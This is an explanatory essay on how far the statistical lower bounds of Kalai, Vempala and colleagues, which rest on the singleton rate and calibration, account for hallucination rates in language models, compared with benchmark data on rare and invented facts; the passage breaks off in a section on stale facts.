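# How much of language model hallucination the statistical lower bounds explain

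## What do the lower bounds say?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible but false statement that a language model produces, as does OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Familiar examples include invented court cases, article titles and dates. People have blamed hallucinations on errors in the training text, outdated information and writing one word at a time, among other causes. Since 2023, the computer scientists Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala, later with co-workers at the AI company OpenAI, have offered a mathematical explanation. They proved that a model whose probabilities match its training text closely enough must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, which depends on how many facts appear only once in the text.

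Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chat model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. This resembles the error that the theorems predict, since nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Whether it is that error depends on whether the date ever occurred in the model's training text and on how later training affected the model's tendency to guess, neither of which the example shows.

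Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model becomes a base model by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its answers. The theorems are about base models, but the DeepSeek-V3 that Kalai and his co-workers questioned through an app had gone through both stages.

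The theorems also apply only to arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from other facts by any rule or pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes these from systematic facts, which follow from rules that a model can learn. It is a systematic fact that 572 is less than 120,523, and a model can get it right without having seen the two numbers compared. The publication year of *The Shining* is arbitrary, so a model has to have read it to know it (the example is from Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*). The distinction is not perfectly sharp. What a person ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary unless that person eats the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts, and they note that people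 often call such mistakes arithmetic or reasoning errors instead.

The last basic term is calibration. The standard example, which goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982, is a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. Calibration doesn't make forecasts useful, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is also perfectly calibrated.

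Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to text. They group together all the statements a model could make that it gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average frequency of the group's statements in the language that the training text came from. They apply this to the content of statements rather than to individual words, because one fact can be worded in many ways. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from this ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

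Base models can be expected to come close because pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that occurs. If a model gave too much probability to some broad class of statements, scaling that class down would improve its score, so a model that has reached the best score it can should have little of this error left. Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise for one such class, the replies to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold.

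### Estimating what the training data lack

Suppose a training set holds ten statements, each giving someone's birthday. Four give Ana's, three give Ben's, and Chloe, Dev and Emil get one each. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the training distribution is one the training data doesn't contain, which in this example means the birthday of someone new. It can't be calculated directly from the data because it depends on facts the data doesn't include.

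We can still estimate the share of future statements that will be new by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once, here three, by the number of training examples, here ten. This ratio is called the singleton rate (or, in some papers, the monofact rate), and here it is about 30%.

Removing one of the ten statements at random shows why this works. The other nine still contain the same fact if the removed statement was about Ana or Ben, but not if it was about Chloe, Dev or Emil. So the removed statement has a three in ten chance of giving a fact missing from the other nine. This chance is the singleton rate, and it is a good guide to how often the next statement will give a fact that is not yet in the data.

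The method is called the Good–Turing estimate. Good (1953) presented it for samples of animals in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and acknowledged Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. An ecologist who catches many species only once should expect that many others have not been caught yet. The estimate needs almost no assumptions about how common each species or fact is. It is crude for a sample of ten statements, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

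The singleton rate is the number of people who appear once divided by the number of statements, not by the number of people. In the example, three of the five people appear once in ten statements, so the rate is 30%, not 60%. A model with a good memory can still get singletons such as Chloe's birthday right, because they are in the training data. Her single appearance matters as a sign of how many other people the source might mention whose birthdays are missing from the data.

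### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala's paper first circulated in 2023 and appeared at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in 2024. It connects this estimate to hallucination. In words, the main result is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − (a term for the ratio of true to false statements) − (a sampling term)

The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's unprompted output that states a falsehood. The right-hand side, after the subtractions, is the floor, the lowest rate the bound allows. In the paper's notation, the last two terms are 3e^(−s)/δ and √(6 ln(6/δ)/n). Here n is the number of training documents, each true statement has at least e^s plausible false alternatives, and the whole inequality may fail with probability δ. Both terms are small when the training set is large and each true statement has a great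 many such alternatives.

The proof assumes an idealised world in which each document contains at most one fact and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The training text contains no errors, and its documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes. The last assumption, regularity, is that once the training data are fixed, all statements absent from them are equally likely to be true. The version above also assumes that these statements all have the same expected frequency, and the paper gives weaker results for worlds that are only roughly regular. Kalai and Vempala chose this idealised setting deliberately, because if a model must hallucinate even with perfect data, bad data cannot be the only cause of hallucination. They also concede that real-world complications might in some respects lower the minimum rate.

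In the birthday example, the five known people account for only about 70% of what the source will produce. A calibrated model must therefore put at least about 30% of its probability on statements outside the training data. For a person who is not in that data, there are 365 possible birthdays and nothing favours the right one, so on average 364/365 of that probability falls on false dates. No guessing strategy avoids this. As Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain, a model that spreads its probability widely over unseen statements puts most of it on falsehoods, because truths are rare among them, while a model that concentrates it on a few has no basis for picking the right ones.

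The bound depends heavily on calibration. A model that only repeats its ten training statements, in the proportions in which they appeared, never hallucinates. The theorem still holds, because this model gives no probability to new statements, while the source gives them about 30%. Its miscalibration is therefore about 0.3, and subtracting that from the singleton rate lowers the bound to zero. So the bound implies that a model can avoid this kind of falsehood only by departing from the statistics of its training text.

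The rest of the argument depends on regularity, which is a severe assumption. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that, taken literally, it implies that a model has almost no chance of stating any truth that was not in its training data. This is about right for strangers' birthdays but wrong for chemistry, where known compounds make some unseen ones much more plausible than others.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

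The 2023 theorem does not account for prompts, which are how most people use language models, or for a model's ability to decline to answer. The 2025 version, by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang, adds both.

In this setting every training example is a question paired with a reply. The reply is either the correct answer or an abstention, such as "I don't know", which counts as valid. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of candidates independently of the answers to all other questions. A question is a singleton if it appears exactly once with an answer; abstentions do not count towards this. With probability of at least 99%, any base model then satisfies:

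error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (a sampling term)

The error rate is the share of all replies, including abstentions, that are false. The number of wrong answers is counted for the question in the set that has the fewest, which for birthdays is 364. Miscalibration is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the replies it rates above a threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to those same replies, which is a milder requirement than in 2023. Kalai and colleagues derive the bound from a more general result that links false statements to classification errors.

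The bound holds even when the model is free to say "I don't know", again because of calibration. Suppose the training text answers nine out of ten birthday questions and abstains on the tenth. A model that imitates this text will also answer about nine in ten, including questions about people whose birthdays never appeared in the text, because the text shows how often writers abstain, not which answers the model lacks. A model that abstained whenever it lacked the answer would make fewer errors, but it would be miscalibrated, and the bound would be lower by the amount of miscalibration. Adding more abstentions to the training text would make the model guess less often, but whether it guessed would still not depend on what it has learned.

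The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version, treats the correct answer to a question that the training data never answered as if it were picked at random after training ended. This is valid because nothing in the training data depends on that answer. No learning method can therefore do better than chance on such a question.

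The best-known claim of the 2025 paper, an application of the theorem, is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This wording is ambiguous, but the definitions settle what each percentage means. The first is a share of training examples, as in the case of Ana and Ben, not of people. The second is a share of replies when questions come up as often as they do in training, so celebrities are asked about far more than strangers. The predicted errors are on people whose birthdays are missing from the data, and the people who appear once are used only to estimate how often such questions come up.

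Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the revised version in *Nature* in April. They kept the singleton bound and the birthday claim, but much more of the argument now concerns how tests reward guessing. They contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text and which models rarely get wrong.

The theorem only partly explains DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates. If Kalai's birthday was nowhere in the training text, a base model that invented a date would be making the kind of error the theorem describes. If the date appeared even once, the model failed to recall something in its training text, and the theorem doesn't explain that failure. In both cases, the model that answered was an assistant, not a base model, and it had the explicit option of not answering.

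### Existence, level and differences

People who say that the bounds "explain" hallucination can mean three different things.

They may mean that the bounds explain why hallucination exists at all. This claim is the easiest to grant and the least informative. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model which gives every string of words some positive probability, as most do, is certain to hallucinate occasionally, so the important question is how often. Das and Srivastava prove that, under assumptions of regularity and rare truths, a model which ever goes beyond its training data almost surely has some chance of stating a falsehood, whether or not it is calibrated. That chance could still be tiny. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) also distinguishes existence from frequency, but for proofs from computability theory. Some hallucinations must remain over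 infinitely many possible inputs, yet enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make them arbitrarily improbable.

Existence in this sense also does not mean that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a machine that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This machine never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of language.

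A more ambitious claim is that the bounds explain how high the hallucination rate is. That depends on the size of the floor. Suppose a base model gave false birthdays in 50% of its replies and the floor for birthdays was 20% (both numbers are invented). The theorem would then guarantee 20 of those 50 percentage points and leave 30 unexplained. If the floor was 48%, the theorem would account for nearly all of them. Uzunoglu and colleagues write that one can estimate hallucination rates from simple statistics of the training data if the model is calibrated well enough. A lower bound alone does not justify that, because it does not limit how far above the floor the rate can be.

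The bounds might also explain why hallucination rates differ between topics or between models. For topics, they give a definite prediction, because Kalai and Vempala prove a separate bound for each type of fact, with its own singleton rate and miscalibration. Details from obituaries or the minutes of town meetings often appear once, so the lower bound for them should be high. Capitals have a singleton rate of about zero, so the bound doesn't imply any hallucination, and models do make few mistakes about them. Books and articles fit less well. Their authors advertise them on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, so few titles should appear only once, yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala accept this and suggest another cause, such as the limited capacity of a model that has to store many kinds of fact.

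The theorem explains less about differences between models. Two base models that learned from the same text have the same singleton rate for every topic, so their lower bounds can differ only if their miscalibration does. If both are well calibrated but one hallucinates twice as often as the other, something the bound leaves out must cause the difference.

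## Is the bound a prediction of the hallucination rate or only a floor?

The theorem limits the hallucination rate only from below, but descriptions of it often make it sound like a prediction. Kalai and Vempala write in their abstract that the rate is close to the fraction of facts that occur exactly once. They also suggest that if half of all posts about people's lunches occur exactly once, a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of what it generates about lunches. Das and Srivastava summarise the 2023 result as a hallucination rate of roughly the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues, however, keep the words "at least" in their *Nature* article.

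### The steps of the 2023 proof

The proof sorts every statement a model could make according to whether the training data contain it. Since the theorem assumes error-free data, every false statement is an unseen one. It follows that:

hallucination rate = (probability the model gives to unseen statements) − (probability it gives to unseen statements that are true)

This equation is exact and holds without assuming calibration or regularity. The rest of the proof shows that a calibrated model assigns a lot of probability to unseen statements and that very little of that probability goes to true ones.

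Calibration links the probability the model gives to unseen statements to the missing mass. To define it, we compare the model with an averaged version of the source that the training text came from. In this version, each statement's probability is the average real frequency of all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. A perfectly calibrated model is identical to the averaged version. Miscalibration is the largest difference between the two in the total probability they give to any set of statements. The unseen statements are one such set, so the model must give them at least as much probability as the averaged version does, minus the miscalibration.

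The blurred copy gives unseen statements almost as much probability as the real source does. Averaging can reduce the missing mass when a group contains both seen and unseen statements. If a seen statement has a frequency of 1% and an unseen one in the same group has 3%, averaging gives each 2%, which moves one percentage point of missing mass to the seen statement. Kalai and Vempala limit this loss by assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Because there are far more unseen statements than seen ones, each unseen statement has a tiny expected frequency. The expected loss is then at most the ratio of true statements to false ones, which is 1/364 for birthdays.

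It remains to subtract the unseen statements that happen to be true, which Uzunoglu and colleagues call the pivotal step. Under regularity, the part of the model's probability that lands on unseen truths is on average no larger than each statement's chance of being true, however the model spreads it. For birthdays that chance is again at most 1/364. (Birthdays are only roughly regular, since Ana's known date rules out her 364 others, but both limits still hold if the source mentions everyone equally often.)

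The hallucination rate is therefore, on average, no more than 2/364 (about half a percentage point) below the missing mass minus the miscalibration. Using the singleton rate to estimate the missing mass adds the sampling term.

### How large are the corrections?

The theorem has to hold with 99% probability over possible worlds and training sets, so it must allow for cases where the loss is far above its negligible average of half a percentage point. Kalai and Vempala do this with Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative can reach 150 times its average in at most one case in 150. Multiplying the average, 2/364, by 150 gives the correction in their bound, 3/(364 × 0.01), or about 0.82.

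After this correction, the floor for birthdays would be below 18% even if every birthday in the training data appeared exactly once, and with a singleton rate of 20% there is no floor at all. The low floor comes from the method of proof and doesn't show that models do well on birthdays. The correction is only 0.08 at 90% confidence, and it also shrinks when there are more possible wrong answers. If a lunch could be any of 1,000 dishes at any of 1,000 restaurants (invented numbers), the correction at 99% confidence would be 0.0003.

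The 2025 proof by Kalai and colleagues avoids the problem by using a threshold. Suppose the training data don't contain a person's birthday, and the model gives 100 dates a probability above 1/364. The right date is equally likely to be any of the 365, so the chance that it is below the threshold is 265/365. On average, 100/365 of the wrong dates are above the threshold. These two fractions add up to one, and would do so however many dates were above the threshold.

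The model states falsehoods in either case. If a wrong date is above the threshold, the model gives it more than 1/364 of its probability. If the right date is below the threshold, calibration still requires the model to give replies below the threshold as much total probability as the source does. At most two of those replies are valid, the right date and "I don't know", and neither can have more than 1/364. The rest goes to wrong dates. The two valid replies account for the 2/364 in the 2025 bound, about 0.005. That term always applies, so there is no average to multiply by 150.

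Luck still affects which dates turn out to be right, but the 2025 paper assumes that the correct answers to different questions are independent, so luck averages out over many people. The 2023 paper doesn't assume this, so its bound has to allow for cases where the lucky guesses all occur together. However, the 2025 bound has a larger sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples.

| Correction for birthdays at 99% confidence | 2023 bound | 2025 bound |
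|---|---|---|
| For the number of wrong dates | 0.82 | 0.005 |
| For sampling, with a million training examples | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| For sampling, with a billion training examples | 0.0002 | 0.005 |

With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and a miscalibration of 0.02, the 2025 floor for birthdays is about 17%. It drops to 9% if miscalibration is 0.10, and there is no floor at 0.30. So when the training set is large and there are many possible wrong answers, miscalibration is the only correction that lowers the floor much, and post-training tends to increase it.

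A billion examples is a high estimate, though, because a floor for birthdays alone requires N to count only examples about birthdays, not all the documents in the training text. With a million such examples and a miscalibration of 0.02, the floor drops from 17% to about 6%. With fewer than about 330,000, the bound gives no floor even for a perfectly calibrated model.

The 2025 bound is also weak when a question has few wrong answers. A birth month question has only 11, so the correction is 2/11, or about 0.18. With a singleton rate of 20%, the floor is then only about 1%, even with a billion examples and perfect calibration. Someone guessing a stranger's birth month would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. For true-or-false questions the correction is 2, so the bound is never above zero. Kalai and colleagues treat questions with few options in separate theorems.

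### A calibrated model that reaches the floor

For facts with many possible wrong answers, a better proof could not raise the floor much. Kalai and Vempala show this by constructing a calibrated model whose hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate. The model stores every fact in the training data. It spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over all unseen statements, and the rest evenly over the stored facts.

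In the earlier example of ten statements about five people, this model would give 14% to each of the five known birthdays, even though Ana's made up 40% of the data. It would spread the remaining 30% over every other combination of person and date. Its hallucination rate can't exceed 30%, because that is all the probability it gives to unseen statements. It is also almost perfectly calibrated when the training set is large, since calibration requires only that the average within each group is right. With a million training statements, its miscalibration is at most 0.007 with 99% probability. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the method is inefficient and produces a poor language model.

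The 2025 paper describes an exactly calibrated model that an efficient algorithm can produce. The model memorises the answer to every question that the training data answer. On all other questions, it abstains as often as the source would and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, its error rate on birthdays is just under 20%, while the floor for a perfectly calibrated model is about 19%. So under these assumptions, no theorem could raise the general floor by more than about one percentage point. This example leaves more room to raise the floor for birth months, where the same model's error rate is about 18% and the floor is 1%.

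But this is no evidence that real models hallucinate only at the floor rate. The artificial model reproduces every fact in its training data correctly and matches the source's rate of abstention exactly, even on questions it has never seen answered. The singleton rate is therefore roughly how often a calibrated model would hallucinate if missing facts were its only problem. A real base model might also confuse Chloe's birthday with Dev's, though both were in its training data. Such errors would raise its hallucination rate above the floor, and the construction does not limit by how much.

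### Why calibration sets no ceiling

A model that gives every possible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated. All the statements form a single group, and the probability the model gives to each equals the group's average frequency, because the probabilities and the frequencies each add up to one. If the statements are birthdays, 364 out of every 365 are false, so this model hallucinates 99.7% of the time. Kalai and Vempala mention this model when they define calibration, and Kalai and colleagues use it to point out that a model can reach zero miscalibration without any knowledge of the language.

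Calibrated models can also have hallucination rates between these extremes. Suppose that Ana's birthday makes up exactly 40% of what the source produces. A model that stores only her birthday, gives it a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over everything else is perfectly calibrated. It hallucinates almost 60% of the time, nearly twice the singleton rate of 30%, because it doesn't store the other four people's birthdays. A model that stored some of those too would hallucinate less and could be just as well calibrated. This is one way that two base models with the same training text and the same miscalibration can have very different hallucination rates.

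Calibration puts a lower bound on the hallucination rate but no upper bound, because it averages probability within groups of statements, and unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones. When a group contains both kinds, averaging takes almost no probability from the unseen statements as a whole, but it can give them nearly all the probability that the seen ones had.

A model that copied the source exactly would be calibrated and would never hallucinate. The theorem allows for such a model but implies that no learning method can find one from incomplete data, except by luck. Calibration alone is therefore compatible with almost any hallucination rate, and the floor exists only because the model also lacks information about unseen facts. In a talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala called calibration "a weak form of accuracy" and noted that any blurred copy of a distribution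 has it.

Real base models are very different from the one that treats all statements alike, but both can have miscalibration close to zero. An upper bound on the hallucination rate would require a stricter measure, such as the distance between the model's probabilities and the source's actual frequencies, without any averaging. The source never states a falsehood, so a model's hallucination rate can't exceed that distance. But nobody can calculate the distance for a real model, because it depends on the frequencies of facts missing from the training data.

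The 2023 bound subtracts the model's miscalibration, which also depends on how finely the statements are grouped. With a single group, a model that treats all statements alike has zero miscalibration, while an exact copy of the source can have a large miscalibration. The exact copy's miscalibration also falls to zero if there are enough groups. The theorem holds for any number of groups fixed in advance, but a poor choice can lower the floor unnecessarily.

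### Innovation in place of calibration

Das and Srivastava bound the hallucination rate from above and below using what they call innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. The 2023 proof starts from the same quantity and subtracts the probability of those statements that happen to be true.

Since every false statement is unseen, the hallucination rate can't be higher than the innovation rate. If true statements are rare and regularity holds, it can't be much lower either. For birthdays, more than 99% of innovation is false on average, and at least 72% is false with 99% confidence. A model with an innovation rate of 30% would therefore hallucinate between 22% and 30% of the time. The model that treats all statements alike fits this pattern, because nearly all of its output is new and false.

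So in this idealised world the innovation rate predicts the hallucination rate, while the singleton rate only gives a floor. But measuring innovation requires running the model, whereas the singleton rate needs only the training data. The innovation rate also doesn't distinguish between reasons for saying something new. It counts a wrong date for Ana, whose birthday was in the training data, the same as a date for someone whose birthday wasn't. If a model's innovation rate is 50% and the singleton rate is 20%, nearly all of the 50% will be false, but facts missing from the data need not explain more than 20 points of it.

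Das and Srivastava drop the 2023 proof's assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency, but keep regularity and the assumption that true statements are rare. The 2023 proof needs equal frequencies only to limit how much missing mass the averaging can lose. A proof that starts from the model's own output doesn't average, so it doesn't need that assumption.

The change matters for large training sets. Without equal frequencies, the correction in the 2023 bound grows in proportion to the number of training statements. For birthdays, about 360 statements are enough to make the bound vacuous at any confidence level, which left open the possibility that a model with enough training data would stop hallucinating. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that still produces new statements. Their limits do not depend on the size of the training set, so a model with an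 innovation rate of 30% hallucinates at about the same rate whether it was trained on a thousand statements or a billion.

More data still helps. A larger training set usually leaves less missing mass, so a calibrated model can innovate less. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of distinct entities appears exactly once, however large the data set becomes. The singleton rate can fall even then, because it divides by the number of statements, not the number of distinct entities. If a hundred times as much text mentions ten times as many people, and half the people in each data set appear once, the singleton rate falls to a tenth of what it was.

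Since the link between innovation and hallucination holds without calibration, giving up calibration reduces hallucination only if the model generates fewer new statements. A model that generates more new statements than a calibrated one hallucinates more. If the missing mass is 30% and a model assigns 60% probability to unseen statements, it hallucinates almost 60% of the time. Yet its miscalibration is 0.3, so its 2023 lower bound is zero, as it can also be for a model that rarely generates new statements.

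Das and Srivastava also derive a floor from the missing mass without assuming equal frequencies, but it is extremely weak because it divides the missing mass by one more than the number of true statements. With a million true birthdays and a missing mass of 30%, the floor is at most 0.00003%, and almost any miscalibration would reduce it to zero. They acknowledge that the dependence on the missing mass is weaker but maintain that the missing mass still controls the hallucination rate. A floor that small barely constrains the rate. A useful floor based on missing facts needs either the 2023 paper's assumption of equal frequencies or the 2025 paper's assumption of independent answers.

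Das and Srivastava tested their results on n-gram models, which choose each word based only on the few words before it. In one test the models learned from records that listed a person's name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. The innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal, which they say one might have expected because the records had so little structure. In the other test the models learned from 2,350 short customer reviews, and human judges and four large language models decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But a text that could not be a review is usually garbled rather than a plausible falsehood, so this test provides little evidence about hallucination as the theorems define it.

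Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models. These are a much harder case because they constantly write sentences that are not in their training data, and many of these, such as a reworded fact or the answer to a sum, are true. As one remedy, Das and Srivastava try counting a statement as new only if its meaning differs enough from everything in the training data. This measure also followed the hallucination rate in the review test. It may work less well for birthdays, since a false statement of someone's birthday can differ from the true one by a single word.

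## What happens when users' questions differ from the training data?

Both versions of the bound assume that the mix of facts is the same in use as in training. The 2023 proof, which has no prompts, compares the model's output with new text from the training source. The 2025 version uses one distribution of questions both to generate the training examples and to weight each question in the error rate. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, since real users choose their own questions.

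The singleton rate estimates how often a user's next question will be about a fact missing from the training data, but only if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

The rest of the argument still holds when the questions change, because a model can only guess at answers that are missing from the training data. Each set of questions therefore has its own lower bound on the hallucination rate, equal to the share of its answers missing from the training data, minus the model's miscalibration on those questions and the smaller corrections. But counting singletons across the whole training text doesn't measure that share.

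### One model, three sets of questions

Suppose, in an invented example, that 90% of a source's birthday mentions are about famous people, and 1% of those are about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. The other 10% are about obscure people, and for them the share is 60%. The missing mass is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%, and in a large training set the singleton rate will be close to that.

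Now take a model that recalls every birthday in its training data and guesses the rest. Its error rate is almost equal to the share of questions with missing answers, which depends on who is asking:

| Set of questions | About famous people | About obscure people | Answers missing from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the training text | 90% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Test split evenly between the groups | 50% | 50% | 30.5% |
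| Users who ask only about famous people | 100% | 0% | 1% |

Every row describes the same model. The lower bound based on the whole training text is less than a quarter of the hallucination rate the test-taker sees, but nearly seven times the rate the users in the last row see.

One remedy is to count singletons separately for each group and weight the results by what users ask. Kalai and Vempala's separate bounds for different types of fact allow this, but their correction for the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to the number of groups. For birthdays at 99% confidence, using two groups would raise the correction from 0.82 to 1.65, leaving no lower bound above zero.

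Separate counts also don't account for differences inside a group. Suppose 100 people in the obscure group get 40% of its mentions and are all in the training data, while the other 900 get 60% and are all missing from it. A test with one question about each person would have 90% of its answers missing from the training data, not 60%.

Miscalibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the source always gives a birthday, but the model says "I don't know" about every obscure person whose birthday it lacks. In the training proportions, this affects 6% of questions, so the model's miscalibration is 0.06. On the evenly split test, it affects 30% of questions, and the error rate is 0.5% instead of 30.5%. Pretraining keeps miscalibration low on average, but questions about famous people dominate that average, so pretraining does little to constrain how the model answers questions about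 everyone else.

Kalai and colleagues expect "even higher error rates" when users' questions differ from those in training, and Kalai and Vempala say much the same about prompts. The example supports this expectation when the questions shift towards obscure people, but contradicts it when they shift towards famous ones. In an appendix, however, Kalai and Vempala note that prompts can cause extra hallucinations but can also make them unnecessary, for instance when the prompt already contains the facts.

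Kalai and colleagues' expectation is more convincing for questions with an unusual form. They suggest that some models may get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong because such questions are rare in training text. But that error doesn't come from a missing fact, so the singleton rate wouldn't predict it.

### How tests of recall choose their questions

Published tests of factual recall are not random samples of the training text or of what users ask, because their builders want questions that current models get wrong. A test that every model passes can't rank the models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA after older tests such as TriviaQA had become too easy. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. The question writers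 saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong.

Later tests filter more strictly. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. When choosing among questions that shared a source or resembled each other, they favoured ones that three leading models had all missed. Finally, they dropped questions that all the leading models answered correctly. This last step removed only 73 questions but lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6. The score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) limited a test called FACTS Parametric to questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer correctly.

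Choosing test questions that other models got wrong can raise a new model's measured error rate. Suppose that half of a pool of questions are easy, with a 5% chance that any given model errs, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. Assume also that the models err independently. A new model would have an error rate of 32.5% on the whole pool. If the test keeps only questions that at least one of four other models gets wrong, the new model's error rate rises to about 51%. If it keeps only questions that five other models all get wrong, almost all the remaining questions are hard and the rate is 60%.

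Test builders also favour rare facts. Haas and colleagues describe SimpleQA as mostly niche knowledge and found that 119 of its questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that interest many users, but these tended to concern popular and therefore easier topics, so they picked the least frequent ones. This hints that users' ordinary questions are easier than the tests, but it doesn't show whether famous subjects make up a larger share of those questions than of the training text.

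Other tests select for rarity directly. *Co-LMLM* (2026) uses a set of 1,399 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, argues that the rare facts in tests like SimpleQA are seldom useful in real work. ByteDance's developers prefer rare questions from professional forums, which may be more useful but aren't a random sample of what people ask either.

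A rare fact may still appear in the training data. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the SimpleQA questions. Cheng and colleagues required a Wikipedia page for every answer because they wanted facts that were probably in models' training data. Many errors on these tests may therefore be failures to recall something in the training text, which the singleton bound doesn't cover.

Haas and colleagues removed 809 of 2,664 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict their use by AI companies. If pages missing from the training data caused many of the errors, removing these questions should have clearly raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but it rose only from 54.4 to 55.0. This is weak evidence that missing pages did not cause many of the errors, since other sites may state the same facts and some publishers may have added their restrictions after companies had already copied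 the pages.

*AA-Omniscience* differs from the bound in both its questions and what it counts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, and used answers from many companies' models to make sure the set was hard enough. Their "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer fully correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. By this definition, a model that answered a thousand questions and got only one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

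So if the corpus-wide singleton rate is, say, 7%, an error rate of 50% on one of these tests doesn't show that a model is far above the lower bound, and an error rate of 2% on an easy test doesn't show that it is below it. A fair comparison requires knowing which answers to the test's questions are missing from the model's training data, and counting wrong answers as a share of all replies.

### Questions about things that do not exist

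Users also ask about people and things that don't exist, by mistake or as a trick. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. The 2025 theorem assumes that every question has a correct answer. It can represent a false premise only approximately, as a question to which the training source always replies "I don't know". Abstentions don't count as singletons, so the lower bound is zero for a test made up entirely of such questions, and any hallucination on that test is above the bound.

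In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured how often this happens. They recombined parts of real names and terms into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in Dolma, an open collection of training text with over two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then asked six widely used small models about the remaining terms and counted every reply except an abstention as a hallucination. The rate was 33.4% when they asked what a term meant or referred to, which assumes that the thing exists, and 16.2% when they asked whether it existed.

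Hallucination rates varied far more between models than between kinds of question. Google's Gemma 3 hallucinated on 73.3% of questions and Meta's Llama 3.1 on 7.3%, although the subjects were equally fictional for both. This tenfold difference must come from how readily the models abstain. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their advantage is general caution rather than an ability to recognise what they don't know.

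The scoring rule probably makes the hallucination rates somewhat too high. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", and anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug can work out what the term would mean. A model that explained the term by making this reasonable inference would count as hallucinating.

Hallucination rates also depend on the kind of fact. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about 15 relations, such as which instrument a person plays, for invented people and things. For some relations, a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal representation of the subject closely approximates the model's answer. The models hallucinated more on these relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula yields a plausible answer for any name, known or not.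 Because the subjects were invented, none of the answers were in the training data, so missing facts can't explain the differences between relations.

### Facts that changed or arose after training

The theorems also assume that the world doesn't change. But a model's training data end at a cutoff date, and people keep asking it questions for months or years afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines a fact's staleness as the probability that it is out of date when someone asks, given that it was true at the cutoff. This probability grows with time, and the singleton bound has no term for it.

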